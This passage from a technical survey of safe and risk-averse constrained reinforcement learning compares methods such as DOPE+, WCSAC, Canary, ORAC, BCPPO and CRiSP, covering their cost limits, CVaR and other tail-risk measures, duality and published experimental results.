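ProSh did better in experiments than the bound implies. It stayed under the limit throughout training on two speed-limit tasks, and after a brief initial period on two Circle tasks. On the Goal tasks, its average cost stayed below the limit, although on the Car version the spread between runs extended above it. CPO and FOCOPS got more reward there but exceeded the limit. The evidence is encouraging but limited, with only three runs per task. The proof that shielding preserves the best reward covers only environments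 without randomness.

### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Stronger guarantees are available for small problems. DOPE+, a method by Yu and colleagues, counts how often each action has led to each next state and calculates how far its estimates could be wrong. It then uses a higher reward than it has measured, to encourage exploration, and a higher cost, to stay safe. If the robot has crossed a square 4 times at an average cost of 0.2, the algorithm might use a cost of 0.7. This added margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so after 100 visits at the same average it would use 0.3.

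Before each episode, the algorithm solves a linear programme over visit counts, as it would if the problem were fully known, but with these adjusted rewards and costs. The pessimism raises the estimated costs of unfamiliar actions, so the optimism about reward has to be large enough to compensate.

The usual measure of lost reward is *regret*, the total shortfall against the best policy within budget over all K training episodes. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions, and d_b the expected cost of a safe baseline policy. With high probability, every policy used in training has an expected cost within the budget, and for large K

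$$\text{Regret}(K) = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^{2.5}\,S\sqrt{AK}}{d-d_b}\right).$$

The symbol Õ omits constant and logarithmic factors. With four times as many episodes, the bound on total regret doubles, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves. If the baseline uses more of the budget, so that d − d_b is half as large, the regret bound doubles.

The agent must know the baseline and its expected cost in advance, because it has no other way to choose a safe policy at first. It runs the baseline alone for a number of episodes that grows as H³S²A/(d − d_b)². With 30 steps (H), 3 states (S), 2 actions (A) and a gap (d − d_b) of 5, that is about 19,000 episodes, before multiplying by the factors this formula omits. An older algorithm, OptCMDP, needs no baseline, but its bound on total violations grows with √K, as does its regret bound.

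In a test with three states and 200,000 episodes, no DOPE+ policy had an expected cost above the budget, and DOPE+ had less regret than its predecessor, DOPE.

### Testing each policy on many possible models

Counting visits is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws many models of how the robot might move and accepts a policy only if its predicted cost is within budget under every model. If five models predict costs of 12, 15, 18, 21 and 28 and the budget is 25, the method rejects the policy, even though the average prediction is 18.8. As the robot collects data, the models become more alike and the method accepts more policies.

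To keep the robot learning, the algorithm also requires each new policy to visit situations where the models are sufficiently uncertain. If the highest-reward policy already does so, this condition changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn and exploration stops.

The guarantee applies to *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give a range of uncertainty with each prediction. With enough sampled models, there is a high probability that every policy used in training has an expected cost within budget. The designer must supply an initial model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that is safe for every system within that limit. The algorithm also has to lower the budget slightly, because even the best sampled model has some error.

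After a finite number of episodes, the algorithm finds a policy that is nearly as good as any it can reach through a series of small, safe changes. It may never find a better policy that can only be reached through unsafe ones.

On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the method stayed within budget in every training episode and came close to the best reward. A version that checked only the average model broke the constraint on both tasks.

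Vignola and colleagues also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. They first gave it recorded real-world drives, and replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Over three runs, the car earned more reward than its initial policy while staying within its limit on collisions. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher collision costs during training.

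## Limiting the cost of the worst episodes

A limit on average cost permits rare disasters, while a limit on every episode can leave an agent too timid to do its task. A tail constraint is a compromise. The designer limits the cost of a chosen share of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%, and the agent still maximises expected reward. (Risk aversion about reward changes the objective instead.)

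### Four ways to measure the tail

Let C be the total cost of an episode. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that C exceeds the budget d:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le \varepsilon.$$

In finance, the smallest threshold that C exceeds with probability at most ε is called the *value at risk*, so a chance constraint is a limit on value at risk. If the robot with three speeds has d = 5 and ε = 0.1, it may go fast in at most 10% of episodes. That would still be true if going fast cost 1,000 instead of 10, because a chance constraint doesn't depend on how far the cost exceeds d. It can even be looser than a limit of d on the average cost. With ε = 0.5, the robot may go fast in half of episodes, at an average cost of 6, which is above d.

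Counting violations can also exaggerate a danger. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that can move twice. Each move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the expected cost may not exceed 1.95. If the agent takes each move with probability 0.9, its expected cost is 1.8, which is within the limit, but it moves twice in 81% of episodes, for a cost of 2. The researchers consider such a policy hardly acceptable where safety is critical, although the cost never exceeds the limit by more than 0.05.

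CVaR takes the size of the cost into account by averaging over the worst share ε of episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that one can calculate it without sorting the episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big\}.$$

The value at risk is one η that gives the minimum. Under a limit of 5 on expected cost, the robot's best policy goes fast 37.5% of the time and at medium speed otherwise. The worst half of its episodes includes the 37.5% with a cost of 10 and another 12.5% with a cost of 2, so their average cost is 8. The formula also gives 8 at the value at risk, η = 2, since 2 + 2 × 0.375 × 8 = 8. It gives 8.75 at η = 5 and 10 at η = 0.

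*Entropic risk* has no cut-off between good and bad episodes. It uses an exponential to give expensive episodes more influence:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big], \qquad \beta > 0.$$

For the same policy, entropic risk is 5.8 at β = 0.1 and 9.0 at β = 1. Entropic risk approaches the average cost, 5, as β falls towards zero, and the highest possible cost, 10, as β grows.

A *spectral risk measure* ranks the episodes from cheapest to most expensive and takes a weighted average:

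$$\int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\sigma(u)\,du.$$

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost at rank u, where rank 0 is the episode with the lowest cost and rank 1 the highest. The weights σ(u) average 1 and never decrease with rank. CVaR for the worst 5% is a special case, with a weight of 0 for the 95% of episodes with the lowest costs and 20 for the rest. A smoother choice is σ(u) = 2u, which gives a value of 6.9 for the robot's policy.

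### The effect on the best attainable reward

Suppose the designer now limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes to 5. If the robot goes fast with probability p, up to one half, and at medium speed otherwise, that average is

$$\frac{10p + 2(0.5-p)}{0.5} = 2 + 16p.$$

It reaches 5 at p = 0.1875, half the previous share of fast episodes. The expected reward therefore falls from 6.25 to 5.125, and the average cost from 5 to 3.5.

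Replacing a limit on expected cost with a CVaR limit at the same threshold d cannot raise the highest achievable reward. CVaR is the average cost of the worst episodes, which is at least the average cost of all episodes, so every policy with a CVaR of at most d also has an expected cost of at most d. The CVaR limit can therefore remove policies from the permitted set but never add any. The same is true of limits on entropic risk and spectral measures.

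If costs are never negative, CVaR is also at most the expected cost divided by ε, which follows from setting η = 0 in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. A limit of 25 on expected cost therefore allows the worst 5% of episodes to average as much as 500.

In the three-speed example, the new policy is still on the trade-off curve, because the best risk-neutral policy with an expected cost of 3.5 is the same mixture. A designer could have obtained the new policy by lowering the ordinary budget from 5 to 3.5.

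Limiting the cost of the worst episodes can reduce reward. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze called GuardedMaze with two routes to the goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2 if a guard is away and 20 if the guard is there. With the guard present in 10% of episodes, the short route has an average cost of 3.8 and a higher reward than the long route. But the worst 5% of episodes on the short route all cost 20. A limit of 5 on the worst 5% forces the agent onto the long route, so the correct policy under this constraint earns less reward than the risk-neutral policy and has a slightly higher average cost.

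### Why the usual multiplier method fails

If two policies each meet a limit on expected cost, an agent that picks between them at random also meets it. This is not always true of a limit on the average cost of the worst episodes. Suppose one policy costs 5 in every episode, and another costs 10 in a quarter of episodes and nothing in the rest. The worst half of episodes averages 5 under either policy. If the agent tosses a coin before each episode to choose between them, 12.5% of episodes cost 10, 50% cost 5 and the rest cost nothing, so the worst half averages 6.25.

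The proof of strong duality relied on mixing two policies to get one whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs. But the mixture's tail cost can be higher than the average of the two policies' tail costs. The proof therefore fails for tail-cost constraints, and the best multiplier may give only a loose upper bound on the reward.

Ghosh and Moharrami describe two further difficulties with a limit on entropic risk. Entropic risk contains the logarithm of an average over whole episodes, so no per-step penalty can represent it, and the problem with λ fixed is no longer an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The best policy may also depend on what has already happened in the episode. A robot that has already incurred high costs may need to behave differently from one that reached the same place at low cost.

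### Adding a budget variable

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula suggests a repair. Once the designer fixes η, the CVaR constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big] \le \varepsilon\,(d-\eta),$$

which is a limit on an expected value. For the three-speed robot with η = 2, the expected cost above 2 must be at most 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Only the fast speed costs more than 2, by 8, so the robot may choose it with probability 1.5/8 = 0.1875, as before.

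In a longer episode, the agent has to track how much of η it has used, so its state includes a budget variable that starts at η and falls with each cost. Sauté RL uses a similar variable, but here the agent may continue after the variable reaches zero, and only the costs from then on count towards the constraint. The result is an ordinary constrained MDP with a larger state.

The last step is to find the best η. Every choice is safe, because the formula never gives less than the true CVaR, but a poor choice lowers the reward the robot can earn. The robot can earn at most 4.375 with η = 0 and about 4.86 with η = 3, compared with 5.125 with η = 2.

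Ghosh and Moharrami apply the same idea to entropic risk, replacing the expected excess with an exponential penalty on the final budget. They divide the possible budgets into a grid and try each value as the starting budget. For a given starting budget and multiplier, standard dynamic programming finds the best policy. Strong duality may still fail, so the algorithm caps the multiplier, which could otherwise grow without limit.

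The new bounds on total regret and total violation grow as K^{3/4} over K training episodes, compared with √K for the older bounds, which cover expected costs. With 16 times as many episodes, the new bounds become 8 times as large and the older ones 4 times as large. The new bounds also contain a factor of (e^{|α|H} − 1)/|α|, where H is the number of steps per episode and |α| is the degree of risk aversion. For 30 steps, this factor is about 190 at |α| = 0.1 and about 10 trillion at |α| = 1. The proof assumes that a policy based on the state and the remaining budget can be optimal.

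Enlarging the state does not necessarily cause the slower rate. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also enlarges the state, for tasks that never end, but it can rely on strong duality and proves bounds that grow only as the square root of the number of steps.

With a neural network, one can adjust η during training. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that counts how often recent episodes have a cost of at least η. If the designer cares about the worst 10% of episodes, the algorithm raises η when 20% of recent episodes reach it and lowers η when only 5% do.

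### Risk per step instead of per episode

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the budget variable by measuring risk over single steps. An *optimised certainty equivalent* generalises the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula by replacing the scaled excess with any suitable function. CVaR, entropic risk and the plain average are all examples.

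For CVaR and a fixed η, their method in effect replaces each step's cost c with

$$\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\max(0,\,c-\eta),$$

and then solves an ordinary constrained problem. Standard algorithms such as PPO can do this, and the designer can apply the same treatment to reward, cost or both. Lee and colleagues proved that there is no duality gap for a fixed η if some policy meets the constraint with room to spare. To cover the search over η, they assume that this holds throughout a range around the best value. Their proof keeps that search outside the dual problem, so it does not establish strong duality for η and the policy together.

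Per-step risk is different from the risk of a bad episode. In Safety Gym, each step costs either 0 or 1. Without discounting, 2.5% of steps are unsafe both for the policy that costs 25 in every 1,000-step episode and for the one that costs 250 in one episode out of ten, so the worst 5% of steps average 0.5 under either policy. When costs are only 0 or 1, a per-step measure depends only on the average cost, and limiting it is the same as setting a different limit on average cost. A per-step measure is more useful when the size of a cost matters, for example if the designer would accept a hundred light touches but not one violent collision.

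### WCSAC: a critic for the spread of costs

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), the method of Yang and colleagues, extends the off-policy algorithm SAC. Alongside the usual cost critic, Q_C(s,a), it trains a second network that predicts the variance of future costs, V_C(s,a), and it assumes that these costs follow a bell curve. The average over the worst share ε is then

$$\Gamma_\varepsilon(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{V_C(s,a)},$$

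where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The fraction is about 0.8 for the worst half and 1.75 for the worst 10%. If an action has a predicted cost of 10 with a standard deviation of 4, Γ is 13.2 for the worst half and 17.0 for the worst 10%. Under a limit of 15, the action is acceptable at the first level but not at the second.

The rest is a Lagrangian method with Γ in place of Q_C in both the policy's penalty and the multiplier's update. WCSAC has no budget variable, so it accounts only for future cost and does not make the policy more cautious when cost has been high early in an episode.

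Yang and colleagues tested it on a Safety Gym robot that had to reach a goal past a fixed hazard, with a cost limit of 15. They trained each agent three times and ran 300 test episodes:

| Agent | Average cost | Worst 50% | Worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
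| WCSAC, limit on worst 90% | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 50% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 10% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met its limit on average cost, but a tenth of its episodes accounted for about 99% of that cost. Each version of WCSAC met its own limit. Greater risk aversion lowered both the cost and the return.

The mildest version of WCSAC had a higher return than SAC-Lagrangian at less than a third of the cost, so SAC-Lagrangian was well below the trade-off curve. Risk aversion probably doesn't explain the gap, because a limit on the worst 90% of episodes adds only about 0.2 standard deviations to the predicted cost. With three training runs per agent, a single bad run could explain it.

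### A bound for any distribution

Accident costs rarely follow a bell curve, since most episodes have low costs and a few have very high ones. On one task in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), the cost limit was about 6.1 standard deviations above the trained agents' average cost. If costs followed a bell curve, the agents would exceed that limit in around one in a billion episodes, but they exceeded it in about one in 500.

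Their method, Canary, instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Pr(C \ge \mu + x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}, \qquad x > 0.$$

A policy is therefore sure to exceed the limit d with probability at most ε if

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1} \le d.$$

For ε = 2%, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the average cost, whereas about two would be enough if costs were normally distributed. Any policy that passes this test also satisfies a CVaR constraint with the same ε and d, which in turn guarantees the chance constraint. Canary therefore chooses from the smallest of the three sets of policies.

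In return, Canary has a steadier signal to learn from. If an agent exceeds the limit in 2% of episodes, a batch of 100 contains about two violations, so an algorithm that counts them has very little data. CVaR for the worst 2% also depends on about two episodes, while the average and standard deviation that Canary uses are calculated from all 100. Tangri and Calliess proved that, as ε shrinks, the relative noise grows in proportion to 1/ε for CVaR but stays bounded for Canary, provided that enough episodes have some cost. If almost all episodes cost nothing, Canary loses this advantage.

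To estimate the variance, Canary uses the square of the total cost. This square is not a simple sum of the costs at each step, but it can be calculated as a sum of step-by-step increases if the agent's state includes the cost so far. For example, when a robot with a running total of 3 incurs a further cost of 1, the square rises from 9 to 16, an increase of 1² + 2 × 3 × 1 = 7. Canary treats these increases as a second cost and updates the policy in the same way as CPO, with a similar bound on violations during training.

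Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three simulated tasks, with a 2% limit on violations. In Ant, a four-legged robot must save its battery, and in Icy Lake, an agent crosses a small grid with slippery squares. The table gives the share of episodes over the limit, then the reward, both averaged over the second half of training. CVaR-CPO combines CPO with a CVaR limit, and the next column shows results for CPO with a direct count of violations.

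| Task | Canary | CVaR-CPO | CPO, counting violations | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2%, 81 | 3.8%, 123 | 3.0%, 203 | 69.4%, 1,321 |
| Point, Goal | 1.1%, 4.0 | 1.5%, 6.4 | 6.0%, 12.1 | 51.2%, 69.0 |
| Icy Lake | 1.6%, 0.67 | 2.0%, 0.93 | 4.1%, 0.96 | 30.8%, 1.0 |

Canary kept violations below 2% in all its runs on Ant and in 87% of runs on each of the other two tasks. CVaR-CPO did so in none of its runs on Ant, 87% on Goal and 53% on the third task. But Canary's caution reduced its reward on Goal to 6% of PPO's, while CVaR-CPO was equally reliable there with a higher reward. Canary is also meant to keep the limit seven standard deviations above the average cost, but the gap was typically about 6.1 on Ant and 5.0 on Goal. It still kept violations below 2% in most runs because Cantelli's inequality allows for distributions far worse than the ones that occurred.

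### Learning the distribution without assuming its shape

A cost critic can also learn quantiles, such as the cost that only 5% of outcomes exceed. Averaging the highest quantiles gives an estimate of CVaR for a distribution of any shape. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use such a critic and prove that its error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε, where δ is the root-mean-square error of the quantiles. For the worst 5% of outcomes, that is about 4.5 times δ, so if δ is 1 and the critic estimates a CVaR of 25, the true CVaR is at most 29.5. If a critic with the same accuracy estimates only an average cost of 25, the CVaR could be as high as 520.

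Their algorithm sets the multiplier λ using the actual costs of recent episodes rather than the critic's estimates. It calculates CVaR from those costs and raises λ if the result is above the limit. In WCSAC, a critic that underestimates danger also keeps the penalty too low. The algorithm's other new part is a set of reward critics trained with random noise added to their updates, a technique called Langevin dynamics, so that they do not all settle on the same mistaken predictions.

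Keswani and colleagues compared it with WCSAC and four risk-neutral agents on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. The risk-neutral agents were SAC and TD3, each with a plain multiplier and with PID control. The new algorithm had the lowest average cost in seven tasks, including one tie with WCSAC. It also had the highest reward within the limit in four, all of them speed-limit tasks, while risk-neutral agents did in the other six. These are the results for four of the tasks, with reward followed by average cost:

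| Task | Safe Langevin SAC | Best risk-neutral agent within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,104, 3.6 | 1,823, 4.6 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,293, 12.5 | 935, 18.6 |
| Point, Goal | 11.0, 16.9 | 16.4, 17.4 |
| Point, Circle | 46.7, 19.2 | 69.6, 4.0 |

On Ant and Point Goal, the costs are close enough for a fair comparison of rewards. The new algorithm earns much more reward on Ant but less on Point Goal. The gain on Ant may not come from the tail constraint, because the new algorithm also learns about reward differently. The comparison covers only average costs, so it does not show whether the agents met their limit on the worst episodes.

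A better test of risk aversion is to change only ε. When Keswani and colleagues did so, the risk-neutral version, which used the plain average, often had costs near or above the limit. Versions that focused on a smaller share of episodes, the worst ones, had lower costs and similar rewards. The risk-neutral version was therefore probably some way below the trade-off curve in that experiment.

Quantile critics do not guarantee good results. He et al. combined one with a budget variable for a wheeled robot that had to drive between obstacles. In simulation, their agent reached the goal in 98.3% of attempts at an average cost of 1.52. CVaR-CPO, which also learns quantiles, reached it in 76% of attempts at a cost of 3.22, and WCSAC in 88% at 1.79. RCPO, which limits only the expected cost, did better than both. It reached the goal in 90% of attempts and had the lowest average cost of the four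 methods, 1.17.

He and colleagues also calculated which actions each trained network might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. For their own agent, all of these actions kept a safe margin in 99.1% of the situations they checked, compared with 97.4% for RCPO, even though RCPO had the lowest average cost. They also ran their agent successfully on a real robot.

### ORAC: exploring despite risk aversion

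In GuardedMaze, a risk-averse agent should learn to take the long route. McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC often did not. It settled on the long route in 60% of training runs when the guard was present in 15% of episodes, and in only 30% of runs when the guard was present in 10%. When it failed, it typically took neither route. They attribute this to cautious exploration, because an agent that overestimates the cost of the long route has little reason to try it and correct the mistake. The risk-neutral agent, SAC-Lagrangian, always took the short route, which its constraint allowed.

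Optimistic Risk-Averse Actor-Critic (ORAC) addresses this problem by using optimistic estimates for unfamiliar actions. It trains several critics for reward and several for cost, and uses their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. During exploration, ORAC uses a reward estimate above the reward critics' average and a tail-cost estimate below the cost critics' average, then shifts the agent's action in the direction that looks best under those estimates. It still trains the policy itself with WCSAC's constraint. ORAC found the long route in 100% of runs with the more frequent guard and in 80% with the less frequent one.

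Unlike DOPE+, ORAC is optimistic about cost as well as reward, and McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee safe exploration.

They also trained each agent ten times on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the Point robot, using 400-step episodes and a cost limit of 10. "50%" and "25%" are the shares of worst episodes that the agent had to keep within the limit.

| Task | Agent | Reward | Average cost | Worst 50% | Worst 25% |
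|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Goal | WCSAC, 50% | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Goal | ORAC, 50% | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| Goal | WCSAC, 25% | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Goal | ORAC, 25% | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Button | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Button | WCSAC, 50% | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Button | ORAC, 50% | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
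| Button | WCSAC, 25% | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Button | ORAC, 25% | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

On Goal, WCSAC with the 50% limit earned 4% less reward than the risk-neutral agent, and its average cost was two-thirds lower. This does not show that risk aversion improves the trade-off between reward and cost, because the two agents had very different costs. The risk-neutral agent exceeded its own limit of 10 on both tasks, with average costs of 15.5 and 19.7. A risk-neutral agent with a limit of 5 might have matched or exceeded WCSAC's reward of 33.8.

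A tail constraint might help prevent such a miss. If a cost critic's predictions are consistently too low, an agent that aims for an average cost of 10 ends up above it, but one that aims to keep its worst episodes at 10 has a margin for the error. A lower budget for average cost would also provide a margin.

ORAC and WCSAC at the 25% level had matching average costs on both tasks, and ORAC earned 0.7 more reward on Goal and 1.1 more on Button. Both differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 3.7.

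On a third task, CityLearn, the tail constraint reduced the reward much more. The agent controls a building's temperature and tries to draw little electricity from the grid, while random power cuts sometimes force it to rely on solar energy and a battery. The cost limit was 720 per simulated month.

| Agent | Reward | Average cost | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 |
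| WCSAC, 5% | −1,418 | 623 | 700 |
| ORAC, 5% | −1,299 | 630 | 703 |

WCSAC and ORAC met their limits on the cost of the worst 5% of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian again exceeded its limit on average cost. The average cost for WCSAC and ORAC was just under a fifth lower than for SAC-Lagrangian, but their penalty for using electricity was more than twice as high. During power cuts, ORAC let the temperature leave the permitted range about 11% less often than the risk-neutral agent.

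### BCPPO: disagreement is not tail risk

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, checked how often a policy meets a limit on average cost while its worst episodes exceed the same limit. They trained seven methods on five tasks, five times each. Of the 175 final policies, 18 were within the limit on average but had a CVaR (the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes) above it. The count is rough because they tested each policy in only 20 episodes, so the worst 5% was a single episode. They also replaced the tasks' own costs with an artificial one that adds a small amount for every action and an occasional spike.

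BCPPO, their new method, is a version of PPO-Lagrangian with PID control and five extra cost critics. Each critic learns from a different random selection of the data. The policy pays a penalty for actions on which the critics disagree. The penalty comes from the Bachelier formula, which finance uses to price options and which gives the expected amount by which a bell-shaped quantity exceeds a threshold. In BCPPO, the threshold is a fixed number of standard deviations above the critics' average, so the formula simplifies to

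$$\text{penalty} = h\,\sigma_c(s,a),$$

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the five predictions and h is a constant. As Hou and colleagues point out, a direct penalty on σ_c with a matching coefficient would be identical. The option formula therefore adds no information about risk. With the default settings, the final penalty is only about 0.002 times σ_c.

σ_c measures how much the critics disagree, not the tail of the cost distribution. Suppose that an action leads to an accident with a cost of 100 one time in ten. Five well-trained critics will all predict an average cost of 10, so σ_c is zero, although the worst 10% of outcomes cost 100. Conversely, critics may disagree about a harmless action because it appears only twice in their training data. The penalty therefore guards against errors in the learner's own estimates. Hou and colleagues confirmed part of this when they retrained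 critics without the data from one region of the state space and found that disagreement rose there.

In the main comparison, no other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task. In 13 of 30 comparisons, BCPPO was at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the other 17, one method had a higher return and the other a lower CVaR. BCPPO's lead on both measures exceeded the uncertainty between runs in only three comparisons. Hou and colleagues did not train the other methods under a range of budgets, so they did not compare rewards at equal cost either.

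It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. Removing it did not consistently worsen CVaR. The multiplier λ scales both the penalty and the ordinary cost, so the penalty disappears whenever λ is zero. On the four-legged walker task, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of the recorded updates.

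## Training an agent to weigh its worst results more heavily

Risk aversion about reward changes the objective but not the limit on expected cost. Markowitz and colleagues built their pessimistic weighting into an algorithm called CRiSP (constrained, risk-sensitive proximal policy optimisation).

### An objective built from ranks

Suppose we rank all of a policy's episodes by return, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The designer chooses a weight function w that rises from 0 to 1 over these ranks, and CRiSP maximises

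$$J = \int u(r)\,\frac{d}{dr}\,w\big(P(r)\big)\,dr.$$

P(r) is the probability of a return of at most r, and u converts returns into utilities. The form comes from cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Markowitz and colleagues usually leave returns unconverted, and the objective is then

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[w'(p)\,R\big],$$

where R is an episode's return and p its rank. The slope w′(p) is the weight on an episode at rank p. If w(p) = p, the slope is 1 everywhere and J is the ordinary expected return. If w is steep at low ranks and flat at high ones, the objective is pessimistic.

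For most experiments they chose a function that Shaun Wang proposed in 2000 for pricing insurance:

$$w(p) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\eta\big), \qquad w'(p) = e^{-\eta z-\eta^2/2}, \qquad z = \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, so z is −1.28 at the 10th percentile, 0 at the median and 1.28 at the 90th. The slopes are:

| Percentile of return | η = −0.5 | η = 0 | η = 0.5 |
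|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.46 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 50th | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 90th | 1.67 | 1 | 0.46 |

At η = 0.5, the worst tenth of episodes gets 22% of the total weight and the best tenth gets less than 4%. Setting η to 0 gives risk-neutral training, and a negative η makes the agent optimistic. If returns follow a bell curve, the objective equals the average return minus η times the standard deviation.

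In the earlier example, one route always returned 5 and the other returned 12 half the time and 0 otherwise. At η = 0.5, the risky route's zero-reward episodes get 69% of the weight, so the route is worth 0.31 × 12 = 3.7. The agent takes the safe route, as it would for any η above about 0.21, and gives up 1 point of average reward. At η = −0.5, the risky route is worth 8.3.

Markowitz and colleagues suggest starting at η = 0.5 and lowering it if necessary. They found that when η is too high, the agent gives too little weight to good outcomes. At η = 2, for example, the best half of episodes would get only 2% of the weight.

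### From the objective to an update

Let S be the *score* of an episode, the sum of the gradients ∇log π over its actions. Moving the policy's parameters in the direction of S makes the episode more likely.

1. To raise the share of episodes that return at most r, make those episodes more likely. In symbols, ∇P(r) = E[**1**{R ≤ r} S], where **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
2. Collect N episodes, sort them by return, and replace the integral in the objective with a sum over ranks. Each return now multiplies the change in w′(P)∇P from one rank to the next.
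3. This sum contains products of one episode's return and another episode's score. Markowitz and colleagues argue that these average zero, and drop them.

The result is

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[w'\big(\tfrac{i}{N}\big)+w'\big(\tfrac{i-1}{N}\big)\Big]\,R_i\,S_i.$$

This is an ordinary policy gradient in which the slope at each episode's rank scales its contribution. The bracket contains two neighbouring slopes, so it is about twice the slope, and the algorithm normalises these coefficients over the batch. (With the Wang function and a positive η, w′(0) is infinite, so a program needs some finite substitute for the very worst episode.)

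To reduce noise, CRiSP replaces the return R with a separate advantage for each action, as PPO does. All actions in an episode share that episode's weight, so a good action in a bad episode is reinforced more strongly. For example, an advantage of 2 in an episode at the 10th percentile counts as 3.3.

The weighting can also make an agent explore varied actions for longer. For a robot whose network outputs an average setting and a spread for each motor, about 68% of actions fall within one standard deviation of the average. The update narrows the spread if such an action has a positive advantage and widens it if the advantage is negative. Bad episodes contain more negative advantages, so giving them more weight slows the usual narrowing.

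### The update is more pessimistic than the objective

The third step of the derivation has a flaw. The scores of two independent episodes are unrelated, but the sum pairs each return only with the scores of episodes ranked below or above it. The scores of episodes with low returns do not average to zero. If they did, the first step would give ∇P(r) = 0 and no update could change the distribution of returns.

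Two other papers derive the gradient without this shortcut: Vijayan and Prashanth (2021), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Distortion Risk Measures*, and Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*. In the notation used here, and with returns as utilities, both results amount to

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[G(R)\,S\big], \qquad G(R) = \int_{r_{\min}}^{R} w'\big(P(x)\big)\,dx.$$

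The coefficient G adds up the slopes from the lowest possible return, r_min, to R. CRiSP instead multiplies the slope at R by the return, or by its distance from a baseline. The two rules can be compared by how much the coefficient grows for one more point of return, since adding the same constant to every G changes nothing on average. If returns follow a bell curve and the baseline is the average return, the growth at η = 0.5 is:

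| Percentile of return | Exact gradient | CRiSP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1.67 | 2.75 |
| 50th | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 90th | 0.46 | 0.17 |

CRiSP is thus considerably more pessimistic than its stated objective. Above roughly the 98th percentile, its coefficient falls as the return rises. These figures are only a guide to the full algorithm, which also uses a critic and clipping. Still, they mean that CRiSP's results are evidence about this update rule, not about the Wang objective.

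The exact gradient is also hard to estimate from a small batch, because the ranks are estimates too. Vijayan and Prashanth proved that the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of episodes if the slope of w is bounded, but the Wang function's slope is unbounded.

### The constrained algorithm

CRiSP adds the rank weights to RCPO, the multiplier method that builds the cost into the reward. Markowitz and colleagues set it out in twelve lines, of which the first and last only open and close the training loop:

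- **Line 2** runs the current policy for a batch of complete episodes, 30 in their experiments.
- **Line 3** updates λ from the average cost in the usual way.
- **Lines 4 and 5** calculate the discounted reward that followed each step and train a critic to predict it.
- **Lines 6 and 7** do the same for cost, with a second critic.
- **Line 8** replaces each step's reward r with r − λc.
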